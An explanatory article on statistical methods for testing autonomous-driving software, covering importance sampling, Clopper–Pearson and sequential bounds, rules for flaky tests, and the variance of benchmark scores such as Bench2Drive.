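A is the highest acceptable number of events per mile, and α is the accepted risk of approving a system that exceeds it. With α = 5% and A set to one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of human drivers in the United States, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) cites Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that no developer could feasibly drive that far before selling a car. Bounding the rate of all crashes takes fewer miles because crashes are more frequent than deaths. Liu and colleagues put the human rate at three crashes per million miles, so one million miles without a crash would be enough.

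Simulated miles cost less than road miles, but estimating a rare failure rate takes just as many of them. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 707.2 million simulations of a car at a simple intersection, which produced 1,028 failures, or 1.45 per million. Running these simulations and those for three other scenarios took three weeks on a computer cluster. A detailed simulator such as CARLA would need far longer for the same number of runs.

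### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of these runs by making dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over all failed runs of P(x) / q(x)

The ratio P(x) / q(x) is the weight of a run. Suppose a hard cut-in happens on one trip in 1,000, and the car crashes in 10% of hard cut-ins and never otherwise. The true rate is then one crash in 10,000 trips. A tester simulates 1,000 trips, half of them with a hard cut-in, and sees about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5%, which is 500 times too high.

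The standard error in this example is about 14% of the estimate. Simulating ordinary trips would take about 526,000 runs to reach the same relative error. Verdicts that change between reruns do not bias the result, because a situation that fails 30% of the time adds its weight in 30% of its runs.

The method can fail where the tester expects no danger. Ordinary trips in the example have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so a single crash on one of them would raise the estimate from one in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000. A tester whose runs happen not to include that crash will report a rate that is far too low, with a small standard error. If q(x) is zero for some situation, such as fog, the tests never sample it, and weighting cannot correct for the omission.

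*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) was an early application of the method to automated cars and used a search program to adjust q automatically. Liu and colleagues apply the method to whole trips. At each critical moment, their simulator picks the car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. The weight of a trip is the product of the ratios at every time step. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, they estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of camera or laser data, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

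### Failures found by a search

Many test programs search for crashes by using each result to choose the next scenario. Averaging their results doesn't give a failure rate, because a better search finds more crashes with the same car. Importance sampling can correct for this only if the program recorded the probability of choosing each scenario, and most searches don't define that probability.

Searches also tend to find the same fault repeatedly. Li and colleagues cite a case in which the program DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in an accident. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the others differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving. The useful result is a list of four faults. A tester who wants a failure rate has to draw a separate sample, because neither 52 in 330 nor 4 in 330 is one.

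Selection also distorts the estimate for a single scenario. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a failure probability of 5%, and a tester runs each of them ten times. By chance alone, about 12 scenarios will fail three times or more. If the tester reports failure probabilities of 30% or higher for these scenarios, the figures are at least six times too high. Using only new runs of the chosen scenarios gives an unbiased estimate. The Apollo experiments are a real example of this distortion, because each rerun reproduced only some of the collisions from the first run.

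### Requiring an upper bound

The buyer of a driving system may need to decide whether it fails too often but have no access to its code. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose accepting such a system only if the upper Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability is below a limit. They tried this on control software for simulated robots, including a simple car that has to reach a goal, but not on road driving. A run failed if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a limit on unsafe behaviour. The researchers ran each program 10,000 times under each condition, with a new random starting state for each run, so the binomial formula applied directly to the failure rate averaged over starting states.

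They set the limit on the failure rate at 5% and the confidence at 90%. The best program for the car failed in 4.60% of runs, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, so they rejected it. The bound was this high partly because they tested nine levels of noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold at once, so they divided the 10% risk of error by nine (the Bonferroni correction). If they had tested only one level, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the program would have passed.

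A certificate of this kind covers only the tested conditions. The best program for another robot failed in 2.87% of runs and passed certification. When the researchers added noise equal to 5% of the measuring range to the robot's sensor readings, the program failed in 38.9% of runs.

GS and colleagues also list how many runs a tester needs to certify a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

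| Failures | Runs needed | Observed failure share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a system is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show that it is below it.

### Deciding when to stop

GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. But a tester who works down the table and stops at the first row the system satisfies takes more than a 10% risk of passing a system that fails exactly 5% of the time, because each row has its own 10% risk. Such a system has a 9.9% chance of passing at 45 runs, and checking again at 77, 105 and 132 runs raises its total chance to 20%. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a failed road test until it passes also raises the risk of error above the stated value.

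One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the checks. If the first check uses half of the 10%, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, the total never exceeds 10%, however many checks there are. A system without failures then needs 59 runs instead of 45. Bounds that hold simultaneously at every check form a confidence sequence. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that bounds have this property if and only if they remain valid at any stopping time chosen based on the results.

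Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is more economical if the tester can name an acceptable failure probability p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. The tester keeps a running total, adding ln(p₁/p₀) after a failure and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a pass. The second number is negative. The test ends when the total leaves the range

ln(β / (1 − α)) to ln((1 − β) / α)

The system is accepted if the total is below the range and rejected if it is above. α is the risk of rejecting a system whose failure rate is p₀, and β is the risk of accepting one whose failure rate is p₁.

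For p₀ = 10%, p₁ = 20%, α = 5% and β = 10%, each failure adds 0.69, each pass subtracts 0.12, and the limits are −2.25 and 2.89. Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept the system. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true value is 10% or 20%, and about 80 if it lies in between. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks needs about 100. (Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives 34 runs for the 20% case, but the formula in that paper yields 54.)

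### Using earlier knowledge

A Bayesian estimate starts from a probability distribution for p that expresses what the tester believed beforehand, called the prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which act roughly like failures and passes already seen. After k failures in n runs, the updated distribution is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k) / (a + b + n)

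If the tester considers all values of p equally likely at first (a = b = 1), four failures in 20 runs give a mean of 23% and a 95% interval from 8% to 42%. This is close to the Clopper–Pearson interval, but here 95% is the probability that p lies in the interval, given the prior and the results. The Clopper–Pearson method instead produces intervals that contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

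The prior matters most when there are few runs. With a = 1 and b = 99, which expresses a belief that p is around 1%, the 95% upper bound is 3.0% before any test and 2.7% after ten passes. Readers who see only the 2.7% can't tell that almost all of it comes from the prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this dependence on the prior. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that p meets the target, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to the RAND mileage problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the method can make the required mileage feasible, but only if there is already good reason to trust the car.

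But a cautious prior can't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a danger. If the log contains only the total number of failures, even an assessor who tries to interpret it conservatively can be too optimistic.

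### A third verdict

Small samples leave so much uncertainty that a set of runs often does not justify a single verdict of pass or fail. Bhardwaj, in a paper on software agents built on language models, adds a third verdict. In terms of failures, a test passes if the whole confidence interval for p is at or below the limit, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is otherwise inconclusive. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that is slightly narrower than the exact interval.

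Suppose the limit is 15% and a tenth of the runs fail.

| Runs | Failures | 95% interval for p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% | pass |

The last verdict is a close one. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 failures in 200 runs ends just above 15%, so a tester who used it would still call the result inconclusive.

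Under Bhardwaj's rule for a whole suite, the suite fails if any scenario fails, and it cannot pass if any scenario is inconclusive. Large suites therefore need many runs per scenario and a correction for the number of scenarios, because some scenarios will fail by chance.

The third verdict also separates two cases that the rule in CORE-RL treats alike. The program for the simulated car failed in 4.60% of observed runs, under the limit of 5%, but it was rejected along with programs that failed in almost 20%. More runs might have shown that the car program meets the limit, but they could not have changed the result for the others.

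## Rules for handling a test that sometimes fails

Many test systems show each test as a pass or a fail, with no place for a confidence interval. Teams therefore use simpler rules to turn several runs into one verdict, or leave out unstable tests. The table shows how often a scenario passes under five such rules if the car fails 30% (p = 0.3) or 2% (p = 0.02) of runs, assuming the runs are independent.

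| Rule | Passes if p = 0.3 | Passes if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 70% | 98% |
| Retry until a pass, up to three tries | 97% | almost 100% |
| Majority of three runs | 78% | 99.9% |
| Any failure in three runs counts | 34% | 94% |
| Any failure in ten runs counts | 3% | 82% |

### Retrying until the test passes

Developers of ordinary software often rerun a failed test and carry on if it passes, which is reasonable because reruns can eliminate most false alarms. tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026) gives the example of a suite of a thousand tests that each fail 0.1% of the time for no good reason. About two thirds of code changes trigger at least one false alarm. Allowing up to three tries per test reduces that share to about one in a million.

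Allowing a test three tries and accepting any pass works if the failure has nothing to do with the software under test, as when a network connection drops or, in a driving test, the simulator crashes before the run produces a verdict. But if the car hits a bicycle and then passes on a retry, the rule discards the collision that the test was meant to detect. A car that fails 70% of the time still passes in 66% of cases if it gets three tries. If an update raises a scenario's failure probability from 2% to 30%, the rule reports a failure only 2.7% of the time.

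### Taking the majority

Three runs produce a majority of passes with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

If a car has a 30% chance of failing each run, it has a 78% chance of passing a majority of three runs and a 92% chance of passing a majority of eleven. More runs push the result towards a certain pass whenever the chance of failure is below one half. The majority therefore shows whether the car fails more often than not, and hardly anyone would accept a car that crashes in 30% of runs.

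Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs is useful when every run has the same correct verdict but the checking program sometimes gets it wrong. For example, CARLA's faulty collision counter gave different counts for the same drive through a street barrier.

### Counting any failure

Someone looking for faults can reasonably treat a single failure as decisive, because one realistic crash shows that the software can crash the car. Amini and colleagues did this in their search, running each scenario ten times and keeping only the worst result.

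As a pass mark, the rule has the opposite weakness to retrying, because more runs make the same car look worse. A scenario with a 2% failure probability has an 18% chance of being flagged after ten runs and an 87% chance after 100. In a suite of 220 such scenarios, ten runs of each would flag about 40. If the team accepts failure probabilities up to 5%, all 40 are false alarms.

### Reporting the rate

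The alternative is to report the share of failed runs with an uncertainty interval and compare that interval with a limit. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest such probabilistic checks, as well as fixed seeds and tolerances, for randomness that developers add on purpose.

This rule can take many runs to reach a verdict. Suppose the limit is 5% and a scenario fails the test if its whole 95% interval lies above this limit. For p = 0.3, ten runs give a fail in 62% of cases and no verdict in the rest, while 30 runs give a fail in 97%. Ten runs can never give a pass, because even with no failures it takes 72 runs to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%.

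Regulators have also had to decide how to treat failed runs in tests of real cars. UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, supported a proposed clause for evaluating unsuccessful test runs statistically. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party removed the clause before adopting the other changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a later amendment, which came into force in January 2021, to improve the assessment of robustness.

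### Discarding the test

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* excludes the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky from the data used to train its program, SDC-Scissor. The program predicts from the shape of a road, before any simulation, whether a car will fail to stay in its lane. Training it required thousands of roads labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

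Discarding such tests is easiest to defend for training data, since a road that is safe in one run and unsafe in the next has no clear label. But the researchers also excluded these borderline roads when they measured SDC-Scissor's accuracy, which was 70% for its best-known configuration. Accuracy on all roads would probably be slightly lower.

A more general argument for discarding has two premises:

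1. If the verdict changes although neither the scenario nor the software has changed, the change is a measurement error.
2. A measurement error carries no information about the driving system.

It would follow that a flaky test reveals nothing about the car.

The first premise is true of some cases, such as the faulty collision counter, but not of the warehouse robot that draws its actions at random, because that variation belongs to the system under test. Apollo's case is less clear because its planner is deterministic, but message timing changes the planner's input, as it could in a real car. Amini and colleagues inspected 40 scenarios with varying measurements and found a physically impossible run in only one.

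The second premise is false even if all the variation comes from the simulator. Suppose a parcel service accepts parcels up to 20 kilograms and its scale has a random error of a few hundred grams. A parcel that passes on some weighings and fails on others weighs about 20 kilograms, because the error can change the verdict only when the parcel's weight is close to the limit.

The same reasoning applies to the merge example, where the failure boundary was 10 metres and the random error had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Three failures in ten runs suggest a difference of about 10.1 metres, with a 95% interval from 9.9 to 10.3 metres. These mixed verdicts therefore place the scenario in a range about 40 centimetres wide, whereas ten passes would show only that it is on the safe side of the boundary.

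*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports an experiment on simulated drives that had ended without a failure. The researchers looked for near misses in these drives and slightly changed the situation at those points. Many of the near misses turned into failures. Near misses are therefore a good place to look for faults, and a rule that discards flaky tests removes many near misses.

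### How discarding changes the failure rate

Discarding flaky tests lowers the measured failure rate if they fail more often than the rest of the suite. In the population from the previous section, 80% of scenarios had p = 0.02 and 20% had p = 0.5, for a failure rate of 11.6%. If a tester runs each scenario ten times and discards every one whose verdict changes, this removes almost all of the second group and 18% of the first. The measured failure rate among the remaining scenarios is 0.03%.

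Discarding flaky tests has little effect on the failure rate if few tests are flaky. Driver.AI, one of the driving programs used with SDC-Scissor, failed 19% of the tests in the final data. If the researchers had discarded 5% of its tests as flaky, and those tests failed half the time, including them would have raised the rate to 20.6%.

Discarding flaky tests can also make the car look worse. With its most reckless setting, BeamNG's autopilot failed 96% of the tests. In a suite like that, flaky tests are the ones the car sometimes passes, so discarding them removes those passes from the results.

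A tester who follows Amini and colleagues and discards only physically impossible runs must check passes as carefully as failures. Otherwise, the tester will remove crashes caused by simulator errors but keep passes caused by them.

### Restricting the scenario

Testers can also get steadier verdicts by leaving out whatever makes them vary, as the team that avoided traffic lights did. This is reasonable if the requirement does not depend on what they leave out. Testing whether a car can follow a bend does not require other traffic, for example, and on BeamNG's empty road the lane-keeping verdict changed in only 0.9% of scenarios.

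Simplifying a test scenario to make its verdict stable also changes what the test checks. If a car fails 30% of the time at a junction with traffic lights and never without them, removing the lights gives a stable pass but hides the problem. Similarly, a test on an empty road cannot check whether the car keeps its distance from other vehicles.

Amini and colleagues describe possible set-ups ranging from a nearly empty map to a city full of traffic. They consider measurements from individual scenarios to be a good guide to the progress of testing and to failures in the simplest set-ups. One such measurement is how far the car strays from its lane. These measurements may not be enough in a busy city, so they call for new measures that remain reliable when the simulator's results vary.

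### Predicting flakiness from one run

Running every scenario ten times takes a lot of computing time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which scenarios are flaky and therefore need the repeat runs. The classifiers use the scenario's parameters, such as starting positions and target speeds, and measurements from a single run, such as the smallest distance to another car.

A scenario is "flaky" here if it showed soft flakiness, meaning that at least one measurement varied noticeably over ten runs, whether or not the verdict changed. For CARLA's autopilot, such variation was far more common than a change of verdict, so a tester who discarded every scenario the classifier flagged would lose many with a stable verdict.

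Precision is the share of flagged scenarios that really are flaky, and recall is the share of flaky scenarios that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers tried four types of classifier with different sets of inputs and reported the best for each set-up. They compared these with a simple method that runs a scenario twice and flags it if the two measurements differ noticeably. The last column of the table shows the score from flagging every scenario, calculated from the number of scenarios that varied on each requirement.

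| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1, classifier with one run | F1, simple method with two runs | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot | 89% | 93% | 85% | 54% | at least 78% |
| Pylot | 92% | 76% | 82% | 61% | 37% to 59% |
| BeamNG's autopilot in traffic | 100% | 93% | 96% | 83% | at least 81% |

The 85% F1 score for CARLA's autopilot must be wrong, because a precision of 89% and a recall of 93% give 91%. It is also not much better than the score of at least 78% from flagging every scenario as flaky, since most scenarios in that set-up were. The result for Pylot is better evidence that the classifiers work, because flaky scenarios were a minority there.

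To see how many runs this saves, the researchers added the classifiers to their search for failures. After the first run of a scenario, one classifier decides whether to repeat it. After each further run, a second classifier, which also uses the spread of the measurements so far, decides whether to continue, up to ten runs. For comparison, they built a version without classifiers that always runs a scenario twice and continues only if the measurements differ noticeably.

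| Set-up | Ten runs of everything | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot | 10,000 | 5,323 | 4,420 |
| Pylot | 10,000 | 7,391 | 3,631 |
| BeamNG's autopilot in traffic | 10,000 | 4,153 | 4,396 |

The classifiers saved 56% to 64% of the simulations compared with running everything ten times, but the worst cases they found were less severe. Compared with the simpler method, they saved about half of the simulations for Pylot, 17% for CARLA's autopilot and none for BeamNG's.

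These figures leave out the simulation time needed for training. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination of simulator and driving system, because they expect that a classifier trained for one combination may not work for another. Each classifier required running 1,000 scenarios ten times. For Pylot, at 5.6 minutes per run, that takes 933 hours, while a search with the classifier saves 594 hours compared with running every scenario ten times. The savings exceed the training time by the second search, provided the classifier still works after developers have changed the driving system.

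### Shortening a test that fails only sometimes

To repair a fault, an engineer needs to reproduce it. If a test fails in 30% of runs, nine runs give a 96% chance of at least one more failure. If it fails in 2%, reaching a 95% chance takes 149 runs, or 14 hours at Pylot's speed. An engineer who has recorded the failing run can avoid the wait by replaying the planner's inputs, as Huai and colleagues do with DeFT. The engineer can also cut the test down to the part that causes the failure.

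Delta debugging is an established method for shrinking a failing test. It removes part of the test and runs the rest. If the test still fails, the removed part was unnecessary, but if it passes, the method puts some of that part back. It repeats these steps until it can remove nothing more. When a test fails only sometimes, however, a single pass does not show that the removed part mattered.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* adapts the method to such tests:

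1. Run the original test repeatedly and group similar failures, because the same test can fail in different ways. Continue with the largest group.
2. Cut off everything after the failure.
3. Remove the first half of what remains, so that the test starts later.
4. Run the shortened test 30 times. Use Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, to check that it fails about as often as the original or more often. Then use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements, to check that the failures look alike.
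5. If both checks succeed, shorten the test further. If not, restore part of what was removed. Stop when the next cut would be smaller than one element.

In one example, a wheeled robot is meant to pass 20 points on a circuit but leaves the course at the 17th. The method drops the last three points and starts the robot at the 9th, and the robot still leaves the course. It also does so when started at the 13th point but not at the 15th, so the method goes back to the 14th. The final test covers four points instead of 20.

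Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so a faster version runs each candidate once and keeps it if the failure resembles the original ones. It runs a candidate 30 times only if the single run does not reproduce the failure, or to confirm the final result. It returns to an earlier candidate if necessary.

The researchers tried both versions on six tests of elevator software, each with a day of passenger traffic, and on three circuits for the robot. They repeated the whole procedure ten times for each. The faster version had a lower median running time in all nine cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

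The shortened tests failed more reliably than the originals. In three of the elevator tests, both versions produced shortened tests that reproduced the failure every time. For the robot, the faster version reached a median reproduction rate of 100% on two circuits and more than 80% on the third. The researchers suggest that runs have more chances to diverge with every extra second of simulation, so removing the irrelevant part removes much of the variation.

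A shortened test is useful for repairs but unsuitable for estimating how often the original fails. Suppose a car drifts into a bad position in 30% of runs and always crashes from there. A shortened test that starts in the bad position fails every time, even though the full scenario still fails in only 30% of runs.

Restarting midway can also create a new failure. The robot starts at the recorded position and heading, but the test's list of points doesn't include speed. Even with the correct speed, CARLA's autopilot crashed after such a restart in a situation it had handled safely in the full run. Comparing the failures with the original group reduces this risk but cannot rule it out. This study did not test cars, so the gain in reliability still needs to be confirmed in driving scenarios.

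### Verdicts that depend on the test's settings

A verdict can also change because of the test harness, the code and settings that run a test and turn its output into a verdict. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) distinguish such changes from flakiness in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*. They tested two world models, neural networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop, with uses in simulation and automated driving.

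Each of the 506 tests consists of two videos, one physically possible and one impossible. For example, a barrier stops an object in one video, and the object passes through it in the other. The model passes if it rates the possible video as more plausible. The researchers ran each test with four settings for how many frames the model could use. Repeating a test with the same setting gives the same verdict, so no test is flaky, but many verdicts differed between settings.

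| Correct verdicts | Cosmos 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | V-JEPA 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 175 | 190 |
| 3 of 4 | 111 | 38 |
| 2 of 4 (inconclusive) | 90 | 36 |
| 1 of 4 | 76 | 38 |
| 0 of 4 | 43 | 204 |
| No complete result | 11 | 0 |

Such a difference is not necessarily a fault in the model. With few frames, the model may never see the impossible event.

The same distinction applies to driving tests. Suppose we run each of two scenarios ten times with a time step of 0.05 seconds and ten times with 0.1 seconds.

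| | Failures at 0.05 s | Failures at 0.1 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Scenario B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Scenarios A and B both fail half of their runs in total. Scenario B is flaky, so more runs would give a better estimate of its failure probability. Scenario A's verdict depends on the time step, so the tester has to find out which time step is right. A failure probability of 50% would be meaningless for scenario A, because that figure depends only on how many runs the tester happened to do with each time step.

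Changes to the harness can also go unnoticed in an overall score. Huo and colleagues found that their code had mistakenly included empty entries in an average. Fixing this raised V-JEPA 2's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but it moved 11 tests to a different row of the table, six to a better row and five to a worse one.

A second change, to how the harness calculates the score, affected 214 tests. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226. This happened because the researchers exclude inconclusive tests when they calculate accuracy, and the number of conclusive tests fell from 470 to 442. Discarding flaky tests distorts accuracy in the same way. Checking only majority verdicts would also have missed 43 tests that got worse, such as those that went from four correct verdicts to three.

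The researchers chose both examples after seeing the results and tested only two models on one set of artificial videos, so the study does not show how common such problems are. It is still a good reason to record the harness version and settings with every verdict.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

A team looking for new faults can run many different scenarios once each and investigate every failure. Rerunning the scenarios that passed would usually find fewer new faults for the same computing time. After a failure, replaying or shortening the test makes the underlying fault easier to repair.

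A team should choose its rule for blocking a release before seeing the results, and should know the rule's error rates. Suppose it runs each of 220 scenarios 20 times and blocks the release if any scenario fails at least four times. If every scenario has a 2% chance of failing on each run, the rule wrongly blocks the release 12% of the time. If an update raises one scenario's chance of failing to 30%, that scenario triggers the block 89% of the time. At five minutes per run, the check takes 367 hours of simulation, which the team can split among several computers. Blocking at three failures instead would raise the 89% to 96%, but would also block 79% of acceptable releases.

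To estimate a failure rate, a tester has to keep flaky scenarios and count every valid run, including any a developer would normally retry. If the log stored only the final result of up to three tries, the scenario with p = 0.3 would appear to fail 2.7% of the time.

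## Comparing driving systems when scores change from run to run

A difference between two systems' driving scores means little unless it is larger than the difference that two evaluations of the same system could produce.

### One extra collision

Under the multiplied penalty, a car that finishes its route without infractions scores 100, and one that finishes but hits a vehicle scores 60. The fewer routes a benchmark has, the more those 40 points change its average. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses both Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes, and Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about two kilometres. One extra collision lowers the average by 0.18 points on Bench2Drive and by 1.1 points on Longest6 v2. If the collision also leaves the car stuck a fifth of the way along, the route scores 12, and the Longest6 v2 average falls by 2.4 points.

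Long routes also leave more room for infractions to accumulate, as *BLUE* (2026) points out. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once every two kilometres on average, at random, but always finishes and makes no other mistakes. If λ is the average number of collisions per route, the score as a fraction of 100 has

mean = e^(−0.4λ) and variance = e^(−0.64λ) − e^(−0.8λ)

| | 36 routes of 2 km | 220 routes of 150 m |
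|---|---|---|
| Collisions per route (λ) | 1 | 0.075 |
| Average score | 67.0 | 97.0 |
| Standard deviation of one route's score | 27.9 | 10.7 |
| Standard deviation of the benchmark score | 4.7 | 0.7 |

LEAD reports similar variation when its trained models are evaluated again, typically about 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2. These are rough estimates that depend on the computer and its settings.

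Short routes make scores steadier, but they also shrink the gap between two systems, so they do not necessarily make the systems easier to tell apart. A car that crashes half as often as the one in the example would score 14.8 points more on the long routes but only 1.5 points more on the short ones. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser++ on demonstrations from a new expert program, its score rose by 11.5 points on the long routes of Longest6 v2 and by 1.4 on the short routes of Bench2Drive. The two gains were about equally large relative to the variation between trained models.

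### Why Bench2Drive uses short routes

When Bench2Drive appeared in 2024, driving systems scored less than 10 points out of 100 on CARLA's long-route leaderboard, which made them hard to compare. A low score on a long route also doesn't show which situation lowered it, and a car that gets stuck early never reaches the later situations. Each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes tests one of 44 types of situation, and the benchmark groups the results into five abilities, such as merging and emergency braking.

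Short routes can hide weaknesses, however. In the LEAD experiments, TFv6 scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to the 96.8 of the expert program that generated its training data. But it completed 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert. HiP-AD and SimLingo had similar scores on Bench2Drive, 86.8 and 85.1, but scored 7 and 22 on the longer routes of Longest6 v2.

### Small gaps on the leaderboard

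The public leaderboard for the benchmark by Jia and colleagues shows one score per system, without the number of runs or an interval. In June 2026, AlignDrive was first with 89.07, followed by BridgeDrive with 86.87, HiP-AD with 86.77 and R2SE with 86.28.

BridgeDrive's lead of 0.10 over HiP-AD corresponds to 22 points on a single route. If BridgeDrive had hit one more vehicle on an otherwise clean route, it would have ranked below HiP-AD. AlignDrive's lead of 2.2 points is better evidence of a difference because it is slightly larger than the variation that the LEAD developers typically see.

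The leaderboard did not include some systems with higher scores, such as TFv6. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a score of 96.52 for an extension of BridgeDrive trained with LEAD data. The published score without the extension is 96.34. Both scores are averages over three trained models, with standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.55, and the paper notes that the difference is within this variation.

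### Differences that more runs do not remove

Two scores may also differ because the testers used different rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the driving system Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when driving too slowly counts as an infraction, and 73.86 under the usual Bench2Drive rules, which measure slow driving separately and allow more time.

The test software can do part of the driving. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a model's planned path into steering, often steers towards the next point on the route instead of following that path. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that ignored all sensor data, drove at a constant speed and steered towards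 the next route point scored 48.57 with the default controller.

On ten routes, one extra collision can change the average by four points, so the gap of about one point between UniAD and VAD under the default controller does not show which system is better. UniAD's drop of 34 points is far too large for a few chance collisions to explain. More runs with the default controller would have made the score more precise, but it would still have been misleading.

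Better rules can also reduce the variation. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a modified version of Bench2Drive with a shorter time limit and cleaner rules for ending a run. Standard deviations over three seeds were substantially lower with the modified version than under the official rules.

### Evaluating again and training again

A researcher can repeat an experiment by evaluating the same trained model again or by training a new model with a different seed.

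In an early study from 2022, *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues trained the driving model TransFuser on three amounts of data. They tested one model for each amount three times on ten long CARLA routes.

| Training images | Average driving score | Standard deviation over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16.8 | 4.6 |
| 167,000 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
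| 228,000 | 32.2 | 4.8 |

The second model is clearly better than the first, by about four standard errors. The third leads the second by only about one standard error, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

The results are weaker evidence that more training data helps, because there is only one model for each amount. When the researchers repeated the training on 167,000 images with another seed, the final model scored 17.5 instead of 26.3. Some of that gap is variation between evaluations, but it still shows that judging a training method by one model is risky. Klingner and colleagues recommend always reporting standard deviations.

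Newer studies sample different kinds of variation. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) selects the best trained model for each method and evaluates it with three seeds. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained three models per method and evaluated each one once, so their standard deviations mix variation from training with variation from evaluation. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* evaluates each trained model several times, which makes it possible to separate the two.

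| Experiment | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One model, several evaluations | This model is better |
| Several models, one evaluation each | This training method is better |
| Several models, several evaluations each | Both, with a separate estimate of each kind of variation |

The variance formula for scenarios and reruns also applies here, with trained models in place of scenarios and evaluations in place of reruns. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between trained models and 1 point between evaluations. Evaluating one model ten times gives an average with a standard error of 0.3 points for that model's score, but 2.0 points for the training method's score. Evaluating ten trained models once each reduces the standard error for the training method to 0.7 points.

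Three models are also too few to measure the variation well. If three scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.9 (95% interval, assuming a normal distribution). For one version of TFv6, all three models had a success rate of 85.6%, which gives a standard deviation of zero. For another version, the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points.

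### Overlapping intervals

*Beyond Infraction Scores* reports intervals for decision accuracy, which is the average of how often a car passes cleanly where it should go and how often it stops where it should not go. A car that always stops scores 0.50.

| Driving system | Decision accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| PlanT 2.0, checkpoint 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
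| PlanT 2.0, checkpoint 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| PlanT 2.0, checkpoint 2 | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.50 |

The intervals for TFv6 and the first PlanT 2.0 checkpoint (a saved version of a trained model) overlap widely. If the two estimates are independent and roughly normal, the 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.05 to 0.13, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

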